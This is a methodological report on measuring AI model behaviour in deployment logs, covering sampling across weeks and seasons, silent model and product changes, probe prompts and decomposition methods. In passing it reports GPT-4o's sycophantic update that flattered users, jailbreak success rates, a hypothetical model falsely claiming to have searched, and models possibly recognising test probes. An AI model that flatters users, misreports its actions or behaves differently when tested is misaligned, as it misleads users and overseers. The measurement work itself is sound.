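Only 3.3% of WildChat conversations contain any politics, so the rise from 4.2% to 6.5% would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. News events are therefore a bigger threat to studies of a single topic than to studies of all traffic. They can also matter more when researchers count users rather than conversations. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a UK survey in which as many as 32% of chatbot users sought political information from AI in the week before the 2024 general election. That figure includes anyone who asked even one political question.

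### What a single week can show

A sample from one full week is much better than a sample from one day because it covers every weekday and every hour, but it still comes from a single point in the year. Before June 2026, every Anthropic Economic Index report drew on seven-day samples, and much can be learned from comparing them.

In its September 2025 report, Anthropic described changes over the previous eight months, including a growing share of use for education and science. Anthropic also noted that the models had improved over that time, the product had gained features and the consumer base had broadened. The time of year is another possible explanation, because samples eight months apart come from different points in the school year. Comparing the two samples does not show how much each of these factors may have contributed.

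The January 2026 report used data from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). The data are a useful baseline for the older models, but only for that time of year. The next sample ran from 5 to 12 February 2026 and contained a million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's API, according to the trade site PPC Land.

Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic between the two samples, and concluded that use had become more diverse. It also reported that almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. So the traffic had mostly spread across existing tasks.

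It is less certain whether this was a lasting trend. Opus 4.5 had come out in the meantime, students were at a different stage of the year, and the February window included the Super Bowl. In the Rutgers panel, questions about sports follow the big games. Sampling error is tiny with this many conversations, but it only accounts for which conversations were sampled within each week. With one week per period, researchers cannot measure how much weeks normally differ.

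If shares like this one typically varied by 1 percentage point from week to week, the difference between two single weeks would have a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, however many conversations each week contained. That would be small enough to detect a drop of 5 points, but not one of 2 points. Sampling four separate weeks in each period would halve the standard error to 0.7 points if the weeks varied independently.

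A seasonal change in one category can also change the other categories' shares, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Coursework was 19.3% of Anthropic's November sample. If half of it disappeared over a holiday and use in the other categories stayed the same, the personal share would rise from 34.7% to 38.4% and the work share from 46.0% to 50.9%. So if the personal share rises while the work share falls, a drop in coursework can't be the whole explanation.

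The continuous sampling in the June report partly solves the problem, because it shows the weekly cycle directly and would reveal an unusual day such as 14 April. It also makes a careless comparison easier to spot. June's weekday figure for personal use, about 35%, is almost the same as November's 34.7%, but the November figure covers a whole week. With weekends included, the June figure is about 37% to 39%, depending on how much traffic falls at weekends. The report covers only part of one year, so it cannot show whether this rise since November is seasonal.

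### Spreading the sample over days and hours

The cheapest remedy is to spread the same number of conversations over more time:

1. Draw conversations from every day and every hour, over several whole weeks, so that no weekday appears more often than another.
2. Convert times to the user's local time before looking at daily patterns. At 10 a.m. in California it is evening in most of Europe.
3. Record how many conversations the product handled each day, and weight the sample accordingly.
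4. When calculating the standard error, treat all the conversations from one week as a cluster, in the same way as conversations from one user.

The third step is easy to forget if each day contributes the same number of conversations, as was roughly the case in the Copilot study. Equal daily samples work well for comparing days, but they give quiet days too much weight in an overall figure. Suppose a product has twice as much traffic on a weekday as on a weekend day. Weekends then account for 17% of its conversations but 29% of an equal daily sample. If personal use is 35% on weekdays and 50% at weekends, the unweighted sample gives 39.3% overall, when the true figure is 37.5%.

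### Comparing the same weeks in different years

Spreading the sample over a month removes the weekly cycle but not the yearly one. Researchers with two years of data can compare each week with the same week a year earlier, so that school terms and holidays match. For example, PPC Land reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from June 2024 to June 2025. Both measurements are from June, so the time of year is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

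Week numbers alone do not properly match weeks from different years, because some holidays move. Easter fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026. Aligning weeks by their distance from the holiday or the start of term works better, and using several pairs of weeks reduces the effect of any single news event on the result.

A year-on-year comparison assumes that the users are similar in both years, and fast growth undermines this assumption. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% in February 2026. It rose only from 58% to 61% among people under 30, but from 25% to 37% among those aged 50 to 64. Since about a fifth of American adults are under 30, their share of all adult users fell from roughly 34% to 28%. These numbers are approximate because Pew changed the wording of the question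 in 2026. Such a shift would reduce the share of schoolwork in any week of the year. The comparison would then show a fall in behaviours that are common in schoolwork, and researchers might attribute it to a change in the model.

Researchers can reduce the effect of changes in the mix of users by standardising to a fixed mix of ages or plans, or by comparing only people who were already users in the first year. The second approach avoids the effect of new arrivals but covers only people who stayed.

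### Fitting trend and season together

With weekly data over a long period, researchers can estimate the trend and the season at the same time. The usual method is harmonic regression, often called Serfling regression after the statistician Robert Serfling, who used it in the 1960s to estimate how many deaths from influenza and pneumonia to expect in each week. It describes the season as a smooth wave that repeats every year:

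y_t = a + b × t + c × sin(2πt / 52.18) + d × cos(2πt / 52.18) + error.

Here y_t is the conduct rate (or a topic's share of traffic) in week t, and 52.18 is the number of weeks in a year. The constant a is the starting level, and b is the trend, the average change per week after accounting for the season. The formula has both a sine and a cosine because the peak week isn't known in advance, and together they can form a wave that peaks in any week. The wave's height above the average is √(c² + d²).

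The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the rate for each week, with the weights described above.
2. Mark the weeks with major holidays, deadlines or news events, and give them terms of their own or leave them out. A smooth wave cannot follow a two-week drop at the end of December.
3. Fit the formula by least squares, which chooses a, b, c and d to make the squared errors as small as possible.
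4. If the year has two high points, add a second sine and cosine with half the period, 26.09 weeks.
5. Calculate standard errors that allow for similarity between neighbouring weeks. Otherwise the trend will look more certain than it is.

Suppose that week 0 is the start of January and the fit gives a = 0.80, b = −0.001, c = 0.06 and d = 0.08, all in percentage points. The height of the seasonal wave is √(0.0036 + 0.0064) = 0.10 points, and it peaks about five weeks into the year, in early February. By early August, the rate has fallen by 0.23 points. The seasonal drop from peak to trough accounts for 0.20 points of this, and the trend for 0.03. Comparing February with August would therefore overestimate the underlying improvement almost ninefold.

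When rates are very low or change a lot, it is better to fit the formula to the logarithm of the odds, log(y / (1 − y)), because this keeps the fitted rates between 0 and 100%.

### Why less than a year is not enough

Between its lowest and highest points, a wave looks much like a straight line. If researchers have only those six months, a rising season and a rising trend fit the data almost equally well. The regression will still produce a value for b, but with a very large standard error. For weekly data with independent errors, the table shows how many times larger the standard error of the trend becomes when the formula includes the season:

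| Length of data | One wave per year | Two waves (step 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.3 | about 60 |
| 9 months | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 24 months | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 2025 Copilot data cover a little under nine months. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found programming much more common in January than in September, and questions about society, culture and history more common in September. They think this is probably because existing users broadened their habits and less technical people joined. That fits Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that new users accounted for most of the change in Copilot's 2024 traffic. But no month appears twice in the 2025 data, so part of the difference could be seasonal. The weekday and hourly patterns are much more reliable, because the weekly cycle repeated dozens of times and the daily cycle hundreds of times.

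Even the 12-month row of the table relies on the season being a smooth wave. If each week of the year can have its own normal level, one year of data provides only one observation of each level, and no calculation can separate a trend from the season. The Rutgers data have this limitation. The drops in schoolwork at Thanksgiving and over winter break are clearly seasonal because they are sudden and match known dates, but a slow change from July to the following June could be either seasonal or a trend.

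Longer series exist but contain less detail. OpenAI has published usage data for July 2024 to December 2025, which covers July to December twice and the other months once. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later update. Writing's share fell 13 percentage points in a little over two years, or about 6 points a year, so two samples taken six months apart would differ by about 3 points because of the trend, whatever the season.

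Growth complicates the regression too, because the formula gives the wave the same height every year. Suppose schoolwork is 12% of term-time traffic one year and halves over winter break, a drop of 6 points. If older users join and schoolwork is only 8% of term-time traffic the next year, the same halving is a drop of 4 points. A regression that predicts a 6-point drop would show the 2-point difference as an unusual surge in schoolwork. Using the logarithm of the odds largely solves this for a topic's share, since halving 8% and halving 12% are nearly equal changes on that scale. It does not fully solve it for an overall conduct rate, which also includes conversations with no seasonal pattern. To estimate an overall rate, researchers should fit the topic shares and the rates within topics separately, then combine them with the weighted average.

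## Changes to the model and the product during a study

The product often changes during a study, usually without a new name, so the assumption in the seasonal examples that the model stayed the same may not hold. A month of ChatGPT conversations may contain replies from several versions, and the conduct rate is then an average that may not match the rate for any of them.

### What can change under one product name

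The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, are only one part of what answers a user. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, list several reasons why ChatGPT might answer differently from the same model in OpenAI's API. They include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the safety filters, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. What a log records about these layers varies, but the usual position is roughly as follows:

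| Layer | Example of a change | What a log usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | The model's name, sometimes with a date |
| System prompt | A new instruction to keep answers short | Seldom the text of the prompt |
| Router | Sensitive questions go to a reasoning model | Sometimes the model that answered, rarely the reason |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks more replies | The text the user saw |
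| Tools | The model gains web search | Tool calls in agent logs, but often not which tools were available |
| Memory | The product adds facts from earlier chats | Rarely what it added |
| Serving software | Requests move to different hardware | Almost nothing |
| Experiments on users | A tenth of users get a test version | Nothing, unless the developer stores who was in which group |

A developer can fill many of these gaps from other internal records, but an outside researcher usually can't. Public collections also differ in what they record. WildChat stores the exact model name and the settings that control how random the replies are. LMSYS-Chat-1M let visitors change those settings but did not record their choices, as Kireyev points out.

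Any of these layers can matter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X because of rogue employees or a bad update.

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through the API endpoint that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behaviour. Another model played a user who was open to delusions and conspiracy theories, in 14 conversations of 20 turns for each version. Negative behaviours such as reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense through the API, and the model referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, the differences were smaller and in the opposite direction. The sample is small, and Kirgis and colleagues had to assume that the weights were identical, but the results are a good reason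 not to treat an API test as a measurement of the app.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early study of drift is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The snapshots were separately available, but a log that recorded only "GPT-4" would have mixed them. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

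| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Direct answers to 100 sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a "jailbreak" prompt meant to defeat safeguards | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs after removing text that was not code | 52% | 70% |

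A model's answers vary between runs, so some would change even without an update. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion questions. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

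The result for prime numbers caused the most argument. The first version of the study used only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test on which "yes" is always correct can't distinguish a change in the model's default answer from a loss of ability. They tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version had actually checked for divisors.

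Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. The drop between these scores doesn't establish a loss of ability, because the composites were easy. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that answered "composite" for those numbers and "prime" for all others would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. Their objection therefore still holds for the revised test.

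The objection limits what the study shows about ability, but studies of conduct measure what a model usually does. GPT-4 did answer fewer sensitive questions in June, regardless of what it was still able to do. The last two rows of the table show that results also depend on definitions. The June version wrote more correct programs but wrapped them in extra formatting, so whether it got worse depends on whether the study measures working code or compliance with the instruction to write only code.

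### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update had reached all users for only about three days when OpenAI began to withdraw it:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI rolled out the update over two days.
- **27 April:** Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy.
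- **28–29 April:** It restored the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither post gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

Suppose the rate rose from 4% to 8%, and half of the traffic on 24 and 25 April went to the new version. A sample from the week of 21–27 April would show 5.7%, which is wrong for both versions. A sample from the following week would also include the new version with a revised system prompt.

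Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences, which can favour flattery. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

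The update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI did not announce it proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and the company admits that its release notes lacked detail. An outside researcher studying ChatGPT that week would have had little warning that the model had changed.

### Serving faults in August and September 2025

The weights and the system prompt can stay the same while the quality of the answers falls. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three faults in its serving systems had degraded Claude's replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives these details:

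- **Routing:** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of them.
- **Corrupted output:** A misconfiguration caused errors in the text of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- **Compiler error:** A hidden fault in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

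Winsome Marketing's company blog, a weaker source, adds that the routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and that about 30% of Claude Code users got at least one degraded reply. These figures are compatible because one is a share of requests and the other a share of users. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

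However, the requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning a user's later requests tended to go to the same server. Some users would therefore get many bad replies and others none, which increases the design effect.

When a fault sends some requests to the wrong servers, its effect on the measured rate of a behaviour depends on when researchers take the sample. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of normal replies and 10% of replies from the wrong servers, the measured rate is 2.1% when the fault affects 0.8% of requests and 3.3% when it affects 16%, even though the model snapshot has the same name in both cases.

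The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults, and that the company identified them only after many users had complained. The faults were harder to recognise because they caused different symptoms on different hardware.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar combination of changes affected Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the API:

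| Dates | Change | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Those of users who kept the default, with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March – 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Those left idle for over an hour, with the same models |
| 16–20 April | The system prompt set strict length limits | Those with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

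The changes affected different traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public versions.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and changed the Claude Code system prompt, so a comparison of all sessions before and after that date mixes the effects of the two changes. Sessions that stayed on Opus 4.6 got only the new prompt, which makes them a better test of its effect, although users who did not switch models may differ from those who did. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and found that the length limits lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus models. The evaluations it ran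 before the release had shown no decline.

Session logs can show that such a problem exists without showing its cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it first, and its reasoning had become shallower. These changes fit Anthropic's explanation, but the audit alone could not have shown whether the cause was a new default setting or new weights.

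Developers also report faults before they know the cause. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the API. The first notice did not include the cause or the share of requests affected. A researcher sampling that day would have known only that the model's performance might be degraded.

### Pinning the snapshot

The simplest remedy is to study one snapshot, either by requesting a dated version through the API or by selecting the log entries labelled with its exact name. Researchers should then report the sample's purity, the share of units that actually came from that snapshot. Kireyev did this for the WildChat conversations and found a purity of at least 99.7% for every model.

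If q is the purity, r the rate for the intended snapshot and r_other the rate for everything else in the sample, then

bias = (1 − q) × (r_other − r).

If 99.7% of the sampled replies come from the intended snapshot, the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points. That is negligible for a common behaviour but not for a rare one. If the intended snapshot shows a behaviour in 0.05% of replies and the other snapshots show it in 5%, the measured rate is 0.065%, almost a third too high.

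Some model names refer to a changing version rather than a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, for example, refers to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues compared August 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with their own from October, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same model as grader. It showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in the testing procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

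*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice while the test was being designed. On two topics, one of which was committing physical violence, the latest version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. A study that used whichever version the endpoint served during that period would have combined results from different versions.

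Pinning a snapshot fixes the model's weights but often little else. The serving faults of 2025 affected snapshots whose names never changed, and the Claude Code changes were all in the product around the model. Developers also retire old snapshots. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which made research on them hard to reproduce. Chat app users usually get the current version, so a study of an old snapshot may have little bearing on what they experience now.

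### A dated change log

Researchers also need a record of changes to the other layers. For each change, it should give:

- the start and end of the rollout, with times and a time zone
- the layer that changed and the text of any new system prompt
- the models, plans, countries and apps affected
- the share of traffic affected on each day
- any experiments running at the same time

A change of grader belongs in the same record, because it can look like a change in the model.

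Developers can compile a record of these changes from their release systems. Outsiders have to rely on release notes, status pages and user reports, which are often late or incomplete. Some companies won't help even when asked. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report contacting several providers about suspected changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply.

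A change log can't include changes that nobody knows about, such as the serving faults before users complained. It can also be wrong. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code's length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Researchers should therefore check important entries against the logged data or with a direct test.

### Daily probe prompts

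A fixed set of prompts, sent every day, can reveal changes that nobody announced. Because the prompts stay the same, changes in what users ask can't affect the result. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Choose prompts on which the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes does not. Include cases with different correct answers, to avoid the mistake in the prime-number test.
2. Send them through the same app, plan and settings that users have.
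3. Before looking for changes, compare two sets of replies from the same version. The difference shows how much variation to expect by chance.
4. Keep every reply, so that a later grader can score old and new ones together.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the third step a null test. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, one of which was whether a model accepts being shut down. Each question had six wordings, which Kaplan treated as a cluster. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the grader, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better grader does.

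If researchers send 200 probes a day and the behaviour appears in 10% of replies, the standard error is at most 2.1 percentage points for one day's rate and 1.1 points for the difference between two weekly rates. They would usually detect a 3-point change within two weeks, but not a 1-point change.

Cheaper probes can detect that something has changed without measuring behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply and tested whether the average probabilities had shifted. This costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 or $332 for two alternatives that use longer answers.

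The study found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at that rate everywhere, a six-month study of one endpoint would have a 35% chance of including at least one. But the rate varied from more than two a year at one provider to none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 changes affected models whose weights are public. The threshold for reporting a change was high, so the study probably missed small changes.

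Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities. For the others, they look for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change in the model can break the near-tie and shift the mix of answers. Neither method distinguishes new weights from new hardware, or a harmless change from a harmful one. Both are most useful for deciding when to run the more expensive conduct probes.

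Any probe can miss changes that appear only in real contexts or affect few requests. A probe that starts a new conversation would not have triggered the Claude Code bug, which required an idle session. An API probe with a fixed reasoning effort would have missed the new default effort. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, 200 daily probes would have reached a wrong server 1.6 times a day on average, and not at all on one day in five.

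Settings can also hide a change in the model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. With reasoning switched on, they looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Researchers should therefore run probes at every setting that users commonly have. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in a small model, so the result does not show how often a commercial update has the same effect.

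Models may also recognise probes as tests. Kaplan found that the probes that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others, but could not rule out that recognition had an effect.

### Staggered rollouts as a comparison

Developers often release a change to some users before others. While both versions are in use, a holiday or news event affects both groups. If the developer chose the early group at random, the difference between the groups' conduct rates estimates the effect of the change, including any part that comes from users changing what they ask.

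Without random selection, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as with the voice models on different plans. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI finished withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from free users overnight and planned to finish with paying users later on 29 April. Suppose that between the morning of 28 April and the same hours on 29 April, the rate of sycophancy fell from 9% to 4% among free users and from 7% to 6.5% among paying users. The estimated effect of the withdrawal is then a drop of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 percentage points.

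The comparison would cover only a few hours, and some paying users might already have had the old model. The method also assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed equally. That is less plausible if the early users volunteered for a test version, because they may be more experienced or use the product differently.

Researchers also need to know which version each user had. If 10% of users get a version that raises the rate of a behaviour from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%. Dividing this 0.2-point rise by 0.1 recovers the 2-point effect but also multiplies the standard error by ten. Recording each user's version avoids this problem.

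A long test phase also makes it harder to date the change. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a site that tested its AI feature for about six months before the full launch. The study used the start of testing as the break, because there was no way to know how the test phase differed from what followed. After that date, the trend in petition outcomes seemed to steepen both in countries with the feature and in countries without it. Without the comparison countries, the steeper trend could have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

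### Interrupted time series

When a change reaches everyone at once, the only comparison is with the past. An interrupted time series estimates the trend before the change, extends it forward and measures how far the later data depart from it. The usual equation, which appears in a slightly extended form in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026), is

y_t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × D_t + β₃ × (t − t₀) × D_t + error.

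Here y_t is the conduct rate in week t, and t₀ is the week of the change. D_t is 0 before the change and 1 from t₀ onwards. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the weekly trend before the change. The level term β₂ is the immediate jump, and the slope term β₃ is the change in the weekly trend afterwards.

Suppose β₀ = 4.0, β₁ = −0.02, β₂ = 1.5 and β₃ = −0.05, all in percentage points, and the change comes in week 20. By week 30 the old trend would have brought the rate down to 3.4%. The fitted rate is 3.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.4%, so the estimated effect has shrunk from 1.5 points at the time of the change to 1 point. The average rate over the 20 weeks after the change is only 0.6 points higher than the average over the 20 weeks before it.

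Several adjustments make the method suit deployment logs:

- **Seasons:** Add the sine and cosine terms from harmonic regression, if there are enough data to estimate them.
- **Gradual rollouts:** Let D_t be the share of traffic on the new version instead of 0 or 1. For a change that the developer later withdraws, D_t returns to 0, and a rate that rises and falls with it is stronger evidence than a single jump.
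- **Different groups:** Give each plan its own level, trend, jump and change in slope. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) does this for groups of users on the programming site Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT's release.
- **Rare behaviours and related days:** Use the logarithm of the odds and adjusted standard errors, as in harmonic regression. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) takes this approach in a study of dark-web warnings against child abuse material. It found no clear jump in the daily rate of warnings when the campaign began, but its 95% interval still allowed for anything from a 25% fall in the odds to a 13% rise.

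The date t₀ must come from a change log or another independent source. If researchers choose the date because the series appears to jump there, they will often find a statistically significant break even when the variation is random.

Even when the date of a change is known, a short and noisy series can mislead. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined visits that ChatGPT sent to a set of web pages before and after work to make them more prominent in its answers. A regression on 26 weeks of data before the change and 21 after it showed an immediate rise of 82% (p = 0.001). The researchers then refitted the regression as if the change had happened on each possible earlier date. Some of these false dates produced jumps about as large as the real one, and the p-value from this placebo test was 0.16. The researchers call the effect suggestive. A simpler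 comparison of the last four weeks with the average before the change gave a 4.85-fold increase, but much of that came from growth that had already begun.

The equation also can't separate the effects of two changes that happen on the same day, such as the release of Opus 4.7 and the new length limits. The same problem arises when users react to a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people develop prompts that work for their purposes and may need new ones after an update to get the same results. They infer this from how people work rather than measuring it, but it is plausible, especially for programmers who depend on a particular output format.

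Suppose a new version of a model falsely claims to have run a search in 4% of replies, up from 2% in the previous version. Over the next two months, users learn to ask for links to every source, which lowers the rate to 2.5%. The model has not changed during those months, and a new user who doesn't know to ask for links would still get the false claim in 4% of replies. A researcher who looks only at the overall rate might conclude that the developer had largely fixed the problem.

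Researchers can look for such reactions by fitting the same equation to measures of what users write. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) did something similar for a Reddit community of people with AI partners, using GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 as the break in daily series of topics and sentiment. For a deployment log, the series could be the length of prompts or the share in which users ask for sources. Limiting the comparison of model conduct to the first day or two after a release gives users less time to adapt, but some will be testing the new model with questions they would not normally ask.

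## Separating a change in conduct from a change in use

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic faced this problem in January 2026. They had graded a week of Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the potential to lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really the user's own, or to actions that conflict with the user's values. They also wanted to know whether such conversations were becoming more common.

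Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so for this question the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, stratified by month, and graded them all with the same method. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

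Over the same period, the six topics with the highest rates all became more common. In the December 2025 sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (the chart in Anthropic's online summary shows about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those about software. But the rate also rose within the high-risk topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

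Sharma and colleagues mention several other possible explanations for the rise. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Users may have become more willing to talk about vulnerable moments, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Better models may also have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose that in a month users rate 1,000 conversations because the model failed at a task and 1,000 for other reasons, and that 60 conversations in the second group and none in the first have disempowerment potential. The rate is 3%. If a better model halves the number of failures, the same 60 conversations are 4% of the total. This could happen within a topic as well as across topics, so the rise within the high-risk topics doesn't rule it out.

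The rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the new models alone can't fully explain it. Anthropic noticed a similar pattern in Claude Code, where the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and the growth was smooth across model releases. This smoothness is only moderate evidence against a model effect, because users may take weeks to switch to a new model or to discover what it can do. Plotting the rate separately for each model would be a better test.

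The study's grading scheme defines a severe case of value judgement distortion as one in which the user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI. If more users do that, the measured rate can rise even if the model would answer any given message as before. Anthropic writes in its summary that "we can't pinpoint why" the rate rose.

### Dividing the change between mix and rates

Researchers who know each stratum's share and rate at two dates can calculate how much of a change in the overall rate comes from changes in the shares and how much from changes in the rates within strata. The usual method is the Kitagawa decomposition, which the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

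Let w_k and r_k be the share and rate of stratum k at the earlier date, and w′_k and r′_k the same quantities at the later date. Then

R′ − R = Σ (w′_k − w_k) × (r_k + r′_k)/2 + Σ (r′_k − r_k) × (w_k + w′_k)/2.

The first sum is the mix component, which multiplies each change in share by the stratum's average rate. The second is the conduct component, which multiplies each change in rate by the stratum's average share. Multiplying out the brackets cancels every term except w′_k r′_k − w_k r_k, so the two components add up to the whole change.

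Suppose that personal conversations grow from 30% to 50% of traffic while their rate of some behaviour rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, and that the rate in technical conversations stays at 0.2%:

| | Share before | Share after | Rate before | Rate after | Mix component | Conduct component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 30% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.20 × 1.1 = 0.22 | 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 |
| Technical | 70% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.20 × 0.2 = −0.04 | 0 |
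| Total | | | 0.44% | 0.70% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The overall rate rises by 0.26 percentage points, of which 0.18 come from the change in the mix of conversations and 0.08 from the change in the model's conduct. The model's rate rose by a fifth in one kind of conversation and not at all in the other, but someone who saw only the totals might think the model had become 60% worse.

The averages in Kitagawa's formula are a convention. The new mix would add 0.16 points at the old rates, and the new rates would add 0.06 at the old mix. The remaining 0.04 arises because personal conversations became both more common and worse. The formula gives half of this joint part to each component. When shares and rates both change a lot, the joint part can be large, and it is better to report it separately.

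The conduct component is usually less certain than the mix component. In this example, with 100,000 independent conversations at each date, its standard error is 0.034 points, compared with 0.008 for the mix component. With 10,000, the conduct component's standard error would be 0.11 points, which is larger than the component itself.

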